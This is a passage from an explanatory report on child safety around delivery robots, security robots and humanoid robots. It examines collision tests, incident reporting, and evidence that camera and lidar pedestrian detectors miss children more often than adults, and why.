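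The speeds in the table are those at which the robot and person meet, so they include the child's own movement. The highest speed tested, 3.1 m/s, is equivalent to a child walking at 1.1 m/s into a robot travelling at 2 m/s. If a child ran at 1.5 m/s towards a K5 moving at its limit of 3 mph (1.3 m/s), they would meet at 2.8 m/s. Knightscope's assurance about 3 mph is therefore reasonable for a child standing still, but much less so for one who is running.

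Even a gentle push can be dangerous if the child falls. In seven of the fourteen tests with the child dummy, its head hit the concrete hard enough to cause a serious injury. The robot's speed made little difference, presumably because the head falls from the same height. A dummy can't put out its hands or regain its balance, so the tests are better evidence of how bad a fall could be than of how often a push would cause one. But toddlers fall easily, and both accounts of the Stanford incident include a fall.

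A lighter robot would not necessarily be much kinder to a child's head. In the simplified model that Paez-Granados and Billard fitted to their results, the severity of the blow depends partly on an effective mass that combines the robot's mass *m*ᵣ with the head's mass *m*ₕ:

*m* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

The child dummy's head weighs 2.7 kg, so its collision with a 20 kg robot has an effective mass of about 2.4 kg, and its collision with the 190 kg K5 about 2.7 kg. Because the head is so much lighter than either robot, it accelerates in almost the same way in both collisions. The robot's mass matters more for the chest, where the 60 kg version of the device carried a 32% risk of serious injury instead of 51%. Mass should matter most when a wheel rolls over a foot, which the tests did not cover.

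A soft surface helps far more, and in the simulations, replacing hard plastic with rubber cut the HIC by up to 93%. By the model's estimate, the risk of a skull fracture stays below 5% if robot and child collide at less than about 1.4 m/s. Both figures are rough. There is little data on how children's bodies break, so Paez-Granados and Billard scaled injury risks from adult data, and they tested only one size of child. The dummy also could not show brain injuries caused by a sudden twist of the head.

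### Too close to see, and approaching on purpose

A robot's sensors can lose a toddler at close range. If its only camera sits 1.2 metres above the ground and sees no lower than 30 degrees below the horizontal, a toddler 80 cm tall drops out of view completely within about 70 cm of the camera, while an adult's upper body stays in view until contact. Lower-mounted sensors can close this gap. Knightscope said in 2016 that the K5 could sense objects less than an inch away, but that doesn't guarantee that its sensors cover every side of the robot at foot level.

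Children also seek robots out, which they rarely do with moving cars. Researchers sent a remotely operated robot, Robovie 2, round a shopping complex in Osaka. When somebody stood in its way, it played a polite request to move, and if that didn't work, it went in the opposite direction. Groups of unaccompanied children deliberately blocked it, and some punched, kicked and shook it. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports that in interviews 74% of the children involved described the robot as human-like, and half believed their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. If so, making a robot look more alive may not be enough to keep children at a distance.

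In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues used these observations to build a statistical model of when such abuse occurs. They combined it with a simulator of pedestrian movement so that the robot could leave before abuse started. The software estimates the probability of abuse from how long an encounter has lasted, how many pedestrians are nearby, and whether they are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. If the probability is too high, the robot heads for a taller person or a busier area, where an adult can intervene.

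The 1.4-metre height threshold is a crude way to tell children from adults. It would classify most six-year-olds correctly but count most twelve-year-olds as adults. This error matters little here because the aim is to protect the robot from groups of small children. Protecting children from the robot is a different problem, and the same manoeuvre could make a heavy robot more dangerous to them. A K5 that drove off with children pressed against it might run over somebody's foot, and heading for a busier area would bring it close to more people.

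Standing still would usually be safer for the children, but they could then hold up a delivery indefinitely, so the operator would have a commercial reason to let the robot edge forward. One way to make stopping work better may be to copy Shelly, a tortoise-shaped robot that withdraws into its shell and stops interacting for a while when children hit it. Its designers told IEEE Spectrum, in *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn*, that other robots could use the same mechanism. On a heavy robot, such a pause would discourage the children and keep the wheels still, but the robot would have to check that nobody's foot was in the way before moving again.

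Robots that perform for an audience create a related danger because the show draws children in. In June 2026, news spread that a humanoid robot had kicked a kindergarten boy in the abdomen at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-western China. Lim (2026) reports in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* that the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick in the robot's martial arts performance. He crouched in pain but was reportedly not seriously hurt. Lim identifies the robot as a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and says another G1 injured a child in March when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi province.

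Lim puts the force of the G1's kick at about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object. In the Swiss tests, the force on the child's chest reached about 1,270 newtons at the highest speed. If Lim's figure is right, the kick is much weaker than a collision with a fast delivery robot. But a foot concentrates force on a small area, and the abdomen has no ribs to protect it.

*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot had worked "as intended". That may well be true of a machine that performs a fixed routine whether or not anybody is within reach. RT en Español, a Russian state broadcaster, reports in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) that the boy's parents said staff were controlling the robot. Either way, a barrier a few metres from the robot would have prevented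 the injury without any improvement in its software, but a shopping centre can't fence off a robot that patrols among its customers.

### Why so few delivery-robot injuries are on record

Starship, Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics run delivery robots on public pavements. There seems to be no confirmed public report from 2023 to 2026 of one of their robots injuring a child. A serious injury would probably have made the news, so this is mildly reassuring, but minor injuries could easily have gone unrecorded.

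At least one indoor collision has led to a court ruling. In March 2024 a serving robot in a restaurant in Chaozhou, China, knocked over a child under four who was running about, and the child suffered a cut above the left eye. The restaurant said its staff had repeatedly told the mother to watch the child. The court found that the restaurant had not proved it had taken adequate safety measures and that the child's guardian had also been careless, and it ordered the restaurant to bear half of the loss. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (方, 2026), a *People's Daily* article on who is liable when robots hurt people, describes both this case and an incident in June 2026, when a robot dog injured a two-year-old girl's forehead outside a shop in Wuhan. Her family said another child was operating the robot.

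The public learned of the Chaozhou case because the family and the restaurant could not agree on compensation. Lawsuits are a slow and patchy source of safety data. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reported in July that a car-park attendant was suing Starship over a robot that she said had knocked her down at work almost three years earlier, in the autumn of 2023. A parent whose toddler gets a bruise is much less likely to sue.

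A national rule makes American companies report driverless-car crashes, but no such rule seems to cover robots on pavements or in shops. Cities can demand reports as a condition of a permit. People can also complain to the company, the property owner or the police, but nobody combines these complaints into a single count. In December 2025 Chicago created a category for delivery robots on 311, its line for non-emergency complaints, which may reveal more incidents if residents know about it and call.

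Volunteer databases depend largely on the press. The AI Incident Database's *Security Robot Rolls Over Child in Mall* collects 27 reports of the Stanford incident, nearly all of them news stories. Its entry for a March 2026 crash, *Serve Robotics Delivery Robot Reportedly Crashed into Chicago Bus Shelter* (2026), is based on a single article. An injury that nobody films or reports to a journalist will probably not be recorded in these databases.

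Even when an incident becomes public, the company usually holds the best evidence. On 26 October 2026 a Starship robot in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and up to nine passengers were hurt. The city's transport company alleged the robot had left before the police arrived. Starship said its data showed the robot had moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. As in Palo Alto, outsiders could not check the company's account against the robot's log. In September 2026 China's highest court confirmed that parties in AI cases can ask a court to collect evidence they can't obtain themselves, according to the *People's Daily* article.

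### Slowing down where the danger is

On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter in Chicago, and two days later a Coco robot hit another shelter. Nobody was hurt. Josh Robertson, a father who had started a petition to pause the city's robot trial, said the outcome would have been different if someone had been on the other side of the glass. A small child sitting or standing there could easily have been level with the robot and the falling glass.

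Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at once, which he called unusual because one normally catches what another misses. But clean glass is hard for both cameras and lasers to detect, so they are likely to fail together. The sensors would also all miss a toddler standing below their fields of view. Coco said that dull light had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had then chosen to steer through the shelter.

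Serve updated its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters, and Coco told its operators never to drive through one, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026). In Tallinn, Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. These measures are quick and sensible because shelters and junctions don't move. A company can mark them on a map, and the robot can slow down or keep away even if its sensors miss the hazard.

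Robots could use maps to slow down outside schools at the end of the day and beside playgrounds at weekends, but this would cover only some of the places where children gather. It would not have helped Harwin Cheng, who was walking past shops with his parents on a Thursday afternoon.

A robot could instead slow down whenever anyone is close, which would protect children without requiring the software to judge anyone's age. But deliveries on busy pavements would take much longer. A one-kilometre delivery takes a little over eight minutes at 2 m/s and almost seventeen at 1 m/s. Slowing down only for children would save much of that time, and Paez-Granados and Billard recommend that robots recognise young children and elderly people for this purpose. But the robot would then not slow down for a child it failed to detect or mistook for an adult. A soft covering would still protect that child,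 because it doesn't depend on detection.

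## Do pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults?

Published audits agree that pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults. The size of the gap is less certain, because estimates depend on the detector and its settings and rest on photographs of a small number of children. It is also unclear how much of the gap remains in a vehicle, which usually has several sensors and records each child in many successive images.

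### Older methods, tested on about 41 children

Brandão used the INRIA Person Dataset, a collection of photographs of people in streets and other urban places, and labelled the people in its test images as children or adults. Other researchers had already published the output of 33 detection methods on these images, so Brandão could compare the methods without running them. When measuring performance on children, the scoring software did not penalise a method for missing an adult or drawing a badly placed box around one.

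Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including the 24 most accurate. The average gap was 4 percentage points across all the methods and 7 points among the best 24. Children's miss rates were on average about 1.3 times those of adults. Brandão's paper gives the 4-point gap as "0.04 percentage points", which must be a slip for a difference of 0.04 in the rate. With a ratio of 1.3, a gap of 0.04 points would mean that adults' miss rates were around 0.13%, but Brandão counts any method that missed fewer than 30% of people among the best.

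The test images contained 589 boxes, about 41 (7%) of them around children. Each child accounts for about 2.4 points of the children's miss rate, so an average gap of 4 points amounts to fewer than two children. The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all tested on the same 41 children. If a few of those children were crouching or standing in shadow, most methods would probably miss them. Brandão's significance test gives a *p*-value of 0.043, but it treats the methods as the sample, so it suggests that the gap is consistent across methods on these photographs, not that it would appear with another 41 children.

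Most of these methods are also long out of date. Nineteen of them used AdaBoost, a technique that combines many simple classifiers, and only two were deep neural networks. For those two, the gap between children and adults was 11 points, well above the average, which was a reason to study neural networks more closely.

### Eight neural networks on driving images

Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors, all neural networks, on four sets of images recorded from vehicles. Two annotators independently labelled each pedestrian's age group, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. The labels covered 19,524 adults and 591 children, more than fourteen times as many children as in Brandão's test. All eight detectors missed a larger share of the children than of the adults.

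| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Children's rate ÷ adults' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | general | 12.64% | 42.47% | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | general | 14.36% | 44.33% | 3.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | general | 5.24% | 26.06% | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | general | 5.12% | 26.57% | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | pedestrian | 36.62% | 53.47% | 1.5 |
| CSP | pedestrian | 37.74% | 50.42% | 1.3 |
| MGAN | pedestrian | 33.58% | 46.53% | 1.4 |
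| PRNet | pedestrian | 44.69% | 61.25% | 1.4 |
| Average | | 23.75% | 43.89% | 1.8 |

On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, so the miss rate for children was nearly twice as high. People often shorten this gap of 20.14 percentage points to "20% worse", which is wrong because a miss rate 20% higher than the adults' would be 28.5%.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. With 591 children and a miss rate near 44%, the sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way. It would be about 12 points for Brandão's 41 children, with a miss rate near 20%. Li and colleagues also compared children with adults separately for each detector on each dataset. Children had the higher miss rate in all 32 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 30.

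They then checked whether having more adults than children had distorted the result. They kept all the children, discarded up to 80% of the adults at random, and found much the same gap each time. But the children's figures were less certain than the adults', because there were only 591 children, and the check used the same ones every time. The check also changed only the test images, so it can't show whether training the detectors on more children would have narrowed the gap.

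The finding about children has held up better than the same project's finding about skin tone. The first version of the paper, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 points more often than light-skinned ones. In the revised version, the difference is 0.44 points in the opposite direction and not significant. The gap between children and adults barely changed, from 19.67 points to 20.14. King's College London's press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), reflects the earlier version. Its headline is also misleading, because the researchers tested publicly available research software, not driverless cars.

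### A small gap can be worse for children

A detector with a smaller gap between children and adults can still miss more children. CSP has the smallest gap in the table, 12.68 points, compared with 20.82 for Faster R-CNN, but CSP missed half of the children and Faster R-CNN missed about a quarter. A company that chose CSP to treat children and adults more equally would therefore miss nearly twice as many children. Brandão noticed a similar pattern among the older methods. The most accurate one missed children 1.83 times as often as adults but still found more children than the next-best method did.

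If a detector misses one group of pedestrians more often than another, it could probably do better for the group it misses more. But the relevant figure for judging which detector is safest for children is how often each one misses children, which the gap between groups doesn't show.

The detectors designed for pedestrians did worse than the general ones. They did especially badly on BDD100K, one of the four datasets, which consists of American street images. Among the people in BDD100K whose skin tone the annotators could label, the specialised detectors missed between 43% and 65%, and the general ones missed at most 8%. The specialised detectors had perhaps learned from a narrower range of streets and coped poorly with unfamiliar ones. If so, some of the high miss rates in the table come from detectors working outside the conditions they were trained for, which a company would try to avoid.

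### Why the overall gap is smaller than the gap by day or by night

Li and colleagues also report the average miss rates for daytime and night-time images separately.

| Images | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 18.80% | 41.25% | 22.45 |
| Night | 37.72% | 63.20% | 25.48 |
| All | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.14 |

The overall gap is smaller than both of the gaps it combines. This can happen because the overall rate for each group depends on how many of its members appear at night, when everyone is harder to detect. If *w* is the share of adults who appear in night images, then

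18.80(1 − *w*) + 37.72*w* = 23.75

which gives *w* ≈ 0.26. The same calculation for children gives about 0.12. Only 12% of the children but 26% of the adults were in the harder images, so the adults' overall rate rose further above its daytime level than the children's did. If 26% of the children had also appeared at night, their overall miss rate would have been about 47.0% and the gap about 23.2 points. Pooling the images therefore makes the detectors look about 3 points less unequal than they are under the same lighting.

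The night figures are much less certain than the daytime ones because they are based on only 71 children (12% of 591), 68 of them from a single dataset. One detector missed 63% of these children, with a sampling error of about 11 points either way. Li and colleagues conclude that darkness makes the bias against children worse, but the average gap between the miss rates for children and adults grew by only 3 points, and it shrank for three of the eight detectors. There is good evidence that detectors miss more children at night than by day, but it is still unclear whether darkness affects the detection of children more than that of adults.

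The results for rain need even more caution. The average gap was almost the same in rain (21.57 points) as in dry weather (21.28). Three of the four specialised detectors no longer showed a significant gap in rainy images, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce the bias. But every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which fits a sample of 20 children, and in a sample that small even a large gap can fail to reach significance.

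### How far the numbers depend on a setting

The confidence threshold that developers choose can greatly change a detector's miss rate. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities at each of four thresholds. It examines posture and occlusion, not age, but includes some of the detectors that Li and colleagues used.

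| Confidence threshold | ALFNet's miss rate | Cascade R-CNN's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.17% | 1.20% |
| 0.25 | 34.11% | 5.63% |
| 0.50 | 43.94% | 8.14% |
| 0.75 | 60.62% | 10.80% |

ALFNet misses 7% or 61% of the same pedestrians, depending on the threshold, which is the minimum score a detection needs to count. Its miss rate rises from 7% to 34% between the two lowest thresholds, so it must have placed a correct but very low-scoring box around more than a quarter of the pedestrians.

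The 44% miss rate for children therefore depends on the detector's threshold. A developer could probably reduce it a good deal by lowering the threshold, which would let through weaker detections and more false alarms for later software to filter. The comparison between age groups is more robust than the absolute figures, because a detector applies the same threshold to everyone, but the gap can also change with the threshold. If children tend to receive lower scores than adults, a moderately high threshold will exclude many children and few adults, while a very low one will exclude hardly anybody. An audit by age at several thresholds would show how much of the problem a developer could solve by changing the threshold.

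### Children in a simulated town

Photographs of real streets never show a child and an adult in exactly the same place, light and weather. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) avoided this problem by using CARLA, a driving simulator. They filled a virtual town with a single type of pedestrian, recorded about 1,000 images from a moving car, and then repeated the drive with another type. They tested DETR, a detector that uses the transformer architecture, which is newer than most of the designs in the earlier audits.

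DETR also did worse on child-sized figures. In clear air, the largest difference in recall between body sizes was 9.45 points. Recall here is the share of people found, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely the detector's box must overlap the true one. In fog at 75% intensity, the difference fell to 3.24 points because the detector got worse at finding everyone, and its performance on adults fell more.

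More encouragingly, the difference disappeared for pedestrians close to the car. But this result measures the detector's confidence in the people it found, not how many it missed. Pathiraja and colleagues also sorted pedestrians into near and far by the area of their boxes, not by distance in metres. A child 1.25 metres tall must be at about 71% of the distance of a 1.75-metre man with similar proportions to fill as large a box. The result suggests that DETR is equally confident about a child and an adult who look equally large, so size probably explains much of the gap. But the car has to get closer to the child for the two to look equally large, which leaves less room to brake.

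The simulation also tested only three virtual children. CARLA offered just 50 pedestrian models, and the comparison used three for each body size.

### Does lidar close the gap?

All of these audits used single camera images, whereas Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls a combination of sensor types "indispensable". Lidar doesn't need daylight, so it might well find children a camera misses at night. No published audit seems to give separate miss rates for children and adults with lidar or with several sensors combined.

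The closest evidence comes from *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023), which studies rare objects in nuScenes, a set of driving recordings with camera and lidar data. The standard nuScenes test puts children, adults, police officers and construction workers into one "pedestrian" class, and adults are so numerous that they largely determine the score. Ma, Peri and colleagues tested the classes separately. In a revised version of the paper that includes detectors from 2026, their best system scored 89.2 for adults and 32.1 for children. Three other systems scored between 3.9 and 6.0 for children.

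These scores measure average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends both on how many objects of a class the detector finds and on how often it is wrong when it reports one. If a detector puts a perfect box around a child but labels it "adult", the child counts as not found, even though a car would still brake for the box. The scores therefore don't prove that cars with lidar miss most children. Ma and colleagues also calculated a more lenient score, which rose to 44.7 for children. By their definition, it doesn't penalise the detector for calling an adult a child, but a child labelled as an adult still counts as not found.

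Their figures for pedestrians as a whole are much better. CenterPoint, a detector that uses only lidar, scored 0.1 for children but found 95.5% of all pedestrians. It probably detected many of the children but classified them as adults. This can't be confirmed from the 95.5%, because so few of the pedestrians were children. If one pedestrian in fifty were a child, a detector could find 96.5% of the adults and only 46% of the children and still find 95.5% overall.

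Labels matter too if the car is supposed to drive more carefully around children. According to an internal Cruise document quoted in InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue*, the company's cars might need "the ability to distinguish children from adults". The best system Ma and colleagues tested could hardly do this beyond 30 metres, where it scored 1.5 for children and 63.9 for adults. Within 30 metres, it scored 37.0 for children and 90.2 for adults. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop, so by the time such a system could recognise a pedestrian as a child, the car would have almost no room left to drive more carefully.

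Ma and colleagues suggest that a small child near the camera looks much like a tall adult further away. Lidar should resolve this, since it measures the person's distance. But when the two sensors give an object different labels, their system takes the position from the lidar and the label from the camera, without using the distance to correct the label.

### Two sensors can be worse than one

Whether a second sensor reduces misses depends on how the software combines the two sensors' detections. Suppose a camera misses 26% of children, as Faster R-CNN did, a lidar detector misses 10%, and the misses are independent. If the car responds to a child whom either sensor detects, it misses 2.6% of children. If it responds only when both detect the child, it misses 33.4%, more than with the camera alone.

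Requiring the camera and lidar to agree also removes many false alarms. As a compromise, the system built by Ma and colleagues discards anything that only the camera detects but keeps what only the lidar detects, with a lower confidence score. As a result, it labels objects far better than lidar alone but finds slightly fewer of them. Among objects of all kinds that were at most 40% visible, it found 83.2%, compared with 84.1% for the lidar detector CenterPoint alone.

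The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Ma and colleagues make a similar assumption to combine the two sensors' scores, and they acknowledge that it may not hold exactly. In their examples of failure, their system and a competing one both fail on heavily hidden objects. The sensors mostly fail together when a child is between parked cars, though they probably fail separately when a child is in the dark, because lidar supplies its own light.

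### Many images of the same child

If misses were independent, a detector with the average miss rates would miss a child in five images running about 1.6% of the time (0.44⁵) and an adult about 0.08% of the time. Both groups would be much safer than with a single image, but the relative gap between them would grow: a child would be more than twenty times as likely as an adult to be missed in all five images, compared with nearly twice as likely in one.

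But the misses may not be independent. A 44% miss rate could mean that the detector misses each child about 44% of the time, or that it nearly always misses some children and rarely misses others. The table gives three possibilities.

| Assumption | Missed in one image | Missed in all of five | Missed in all of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each child has a 44% chance of a miss in each image | 44% | 1.6% | 0.03% |
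| 40% of children have a 95% chance, the rest 10% | 44% | 31% | 24% |
| The detector always misses the same 44% of children | 44% | 44% | 44% |

An audit of single photographs would give the same result in all three cases. A miss rate of 44% could mean that a car would almost always find a child within half a second, or that it would fail to find nearly half of all children.

How much a miss matters probably depends on its cause. If the child is too small in the image, the child becomes easier to detect as the car approaches. Suppose a child is standing in plain view 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. The car needs 14.4 metres to stop, so the detector has about 3.2 seconds to find the child before the car must brake. At ten images a second, it gets about 32 attempts, and the child appears larger in each one. These later attempts help much less if the cause is poor contrast.

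To avoid false alarms, a developer might also require a detection in three successive images before the car responds. If misses are independent and occur at the average rates above, the detector would meet this requirement within five images for about 65% of adults but only 33% of children. Under this requirement, repeated images help less than the simple calculation suggests, and the shortfall is larger for children.

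### What only the companies can measure

Newer research has done little to fill these gaps. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) surveys earlier work on bias in driverless vehicles in only one paragraph, and its experiments test whether language models choose to yield to pedestrians, not whether detectors find them. The companies have far more relevant data, but none appears to have published how often its detector misses children.

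The little information that has leaked is hard to interpret. Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors' Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* describes reporting by The Intercept that Cruise's cars had so much trouble recognising children "in certain scenarios" that they risked hitting them. Cruise disputed this, and nobody outside the company could compare its detector with those in the audits without knowing the scenarios or the rates.

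Crash statistics can't replace tests that compare how well detectors recognize children and adults. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's comparison with human drivers. A fleet could achieve such a figure and still be worse at detecting children than adults, because few serious crashes involve a child on foot. Splitting the statistics by age wouldn't help much yet, because few collisions with children have been recorded.

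A company could learn much more from its ordinary recordings. Once a child is close enough for every sensor to detect, engineers can go back through the images to find when the child first came into view and when the detector first responded. They could then compare that delay for children and adults. If it were half a second longer for children, a car at 40 km/h would travel an extra 5.6 metres before responding, more than a third of the distance it needs to stop.

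## Why are children harder to detect?

The audits measure how often detectors miss children but do little to explain why, and the remedy depends on the cause. If detectors miss children because a small body fills few pixels, sharper cameras and slower cars will help. If they miss children because their training images show mostly adults, developers need to add more images of children. Brandão mentions both explanations and adds that children are "more varied walkers" who run, play and bend down to pick things up, but does not test these explanations against each other.

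### Fewer pixels

A person's height in an image follows from similar triangles. Rays of light from the head and the feet cross at the camera's lens, forming a large triangle in front of it and a small one with the same proportions behind it. If a person of real height *H* stands at distance *d*, and *f* is the camera's focal length measured in pixels, the person's height in the image is

*h* = *fH* / *d*

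In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.75 metres tall is 50 pixels tall at 35 metres, but a child 1 metre tall has to be within 20 metres to appear that large.

Real cameras give similar results. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, present driving images from around Grenoble, some taken with two thermal cameras whose focal lengths work out at about 820 and 1,170 pixels. They calculate that at 50 metres the adult is 28.8 pixels tall in the first camera and 40.8 in the second, while the child is 16.5 pixels tall in the first and 23.3 in the second.

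The child is also narrower, so a child with an adult's proportions would fill only about a third as many pixels as the adult. Neural networks usually process an image in stages, each coarser than the one before. In a layer 16 times coarser than the original image, the adult seen by the first Grenoble camera is about two cells tall and the child about one, too few to show the child's head and legs separately.

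Detectors are known to do badly on small figures of any age. Li and colleagues also found that the people missed by the eight detectors they tested tended to have small bounding boxes, and that children did too. But this doesn't show that the detectors missed children because their boxes were small, since something else about children could also make them hard to detect.

### What the 50-pixel rule does to the gap

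The 50-pixel minimum that Li and colleagues used is a long-standing convention. *Exploring Human Vision Driven Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2015) applies a similar rule and also requires more than 65% of the person to be visible.

Suppose the camera again has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and adults and children are spread evenly along a street between 5 and 35 metres from the car. The table shows each group's median height in pixels, with and without the rule.

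| People included | Adults, 1.75 m tall | Children, 1 m tall |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 88 pixels | 50 pixels |
| Only those at least 50 pixels tall | 88 pixels | 80 pixels |

The rule removes half of the children and none of the adults. The remaining children are closer to the car, and most of the difference in pixel height disappears. A test with this rule therefore compares nearby children with adults at all distances, which probably makes the measured gap smaller than it would be at equal distances. The rule may also explain part of the shortage of children in the audits.

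The test can exclude a child even when the car has only just enough room to stop. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 20.7 metres to stop. At that distance, the test leaves out the child, who is 48 pixels tall, but counts the adult, who is 85 pixels tall.

### Fewer laser points

Lidar also collects less information from a small body. *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card for the nuScenes recordings, lists 9,655 laser points in 2,066 bounding boxes around children, and 2,156,470 points in 208,240 boxes around adults. The average is 4.7 points per box for children and 10.4 for adults.

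Size alone could produce this difference. The number of points depends on the area facing the sensor, so a child about 1.2 metres tall would receive roughly 4.7 points where an adult received 10.4. But the averages don't control for distance. Construction workers averaged 15.2 points and police officers 12.6, although they are adults too, probably because they stood closer to the car or in clearer view. Children may also have stood closer or further away than other pedestrians.

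A lidar's laser beams spread apart with distance, so fewer of them hit a person who is farther away. The lidar used for nuScenes has 32 beams, one above another, about 1.3 degrees apart. At 20 metres the gap between neighbouring beams is about 45 cm, so roughly four beams hit the adult and two hit the child. At 40 metres two hit the adult and one hits the child. The spacing also limits how accurately the lidar can measure height, because at 20 metres the top of a child's head may be up to 45 cm above the highest point the laser hits.

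With so few points, a detector has little to distinguish a child from a bin or a bollard. Ma and colleagues split the test examples of each class in half by number of laser points. Their best system, which also uses a camera, scored 43.9 for the children with more points and 14.0 for those with fewer. For adults, the scores were 93.3 and 80.1. These scores penalise a system for labelling a child as an adult, so part of the drop for children with fewer points may come from children it detected but mislabelled.

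Developers also filter lidar data with a rule similar to the 50-pixel one. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) describes a method for training roadside lidar detectors on simulated streets. The training data exclude any box containing fewer than five lidar points. In one real dataset used to calibrate the simulation, pedestrians 10 metres away have a median of 70 points. If the number falls with the square of the distance, an adult would drop below five points at about 37 metres, and a child with a third of the adult's area would do so at about 21 metres.

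A child in a stroller sits low inside a frame, often under a hood, with legs hidden or folded, so the sensors don't record the shape of a walking person. Ma and colleagues write that even humans struggle to find strollers in lidar data. Detecting the adult pushing the stroller is not quite enough, because the stroller enters the road first, perhaps a metre ahead. A carried child may appear only as a bulge on the adult's body, but this matters less, since a car that avoids the adult also avoids the child.

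### Half-hidden bodies

Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured how much more often detectors miss pedestrians when a particular point on the body is hidden than when it is visible. Their data covered 194,909 pedestrians and recorded whether each of 17 points, such as the knees, wrists and eyes, was visible. The table gives the average increase in miss rate when a point is hidden, across the eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

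| Hidden part | Increase in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Ankle, knee or hip | 21.1 percentage points |
| Wrist, elbow or shoulder | 12.2 points |
| Eye, ear or nose | 4.7 points |

The result for the lower body suggests that people standing behind a parked car are harder to detect. A bonnet 90 cm high hides about half of a 1.75-metre adult, nearly three-quarters of a 1.25-metre seven-year-old (including the hips, wrists and elbows), and all of a 90 cm toddler. The same car should therefore make a child harder to detect than an adult, but how much harder is unknown because Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not label age. The increases in the table can't simply be added together, since a car that hides someone's ankles often hides their knees and hips too.

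Covering the whole head would probably raise the miss rate by more than the low figure of 4.7 points given for the head. Khoshkdahan and colleagues count an eye as hidden when the person's own head is in the way, so many people with hidden eyes were facing away from the camera, and the detectors found people more easily from behind than from the front.

Hiding part of the body affects some detectors much more than others. A hidden knee raised the miss rate by about 34 points for YOLOv12-X, a general detector, but by only about 7 for a version of Cascade R-CNN trained for pedestrians. The obstacles were the same for both, so part of the difficulty comes from the detector, and developers may be able to reduce it.

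Occlusion probably explains little of the gap that Li and colleagues measured, because they excluded pedestrians who were more than slightly hidden. On real streets, occlusion adds to that gap. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, calls partial occlusion a "critical failure mode".

A detector can also drop a child who is in full view from its output. Detectors often draw several boxes around one person, so the software keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it too much, commonly by more than 50%. Suppose an adult's box is 175 pixels tall and 60 wide, and an older child standing directly in front has a box of 140 by 50. The overlap is 67%, so the software may delete the child's box as a duplicate. A smaller child's box of 100 by 40 would overlap by only 38%, so the software would keep it. Children often walk close to their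 parents, but none of the audits reports how many misses this causes.

### Do children's movements make them harder to detect?

The evidence on posture gives only limited support to Brandão's suggestion about varied movement. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed pedestrians whose legs were straight and close together, as when standing, more often than those whose legs were apart or bent, as when walking. The difference was 6.8 points on average. The detectors also missed people with straight arms 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow. A child who is walking or running may therefore be easier to detect than one standing still at the kerb.

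The study did not analyse crouching, crawling or bending down separately, though these are the postures a detector trained on upright adults is most likely to miss. It found that the miss rate for people seen from the side was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. People of any age are usually seen from the side when they cross the road in front of a car.

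### What a detector learns from adults

Children have different body proportions from adults. A toddler's head makes up about a fifth of their height, compared with roughly an eighth for an adult, and their legs are relatively short. A detector trained mostly on adults may give a child's box a lower score because of these differences. Brandão suggests that the most accurate of the older methods were fitted too closely to datasets full of adults, which would explain why all 24 of them did worse on children.

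A detector trained on adults might also learn to expect a head near the horizon. If a camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, anything 1.5 metres tall reaches the horizon in the image, however far away it is. A standing adult of 1.75 metres therefore always crosses the horizon, while the head of a 1-metre child is always below it. There seems to be no published test of whether detectors rely on head position, but if they do, children would be harder to detect even when they appear large in the image.

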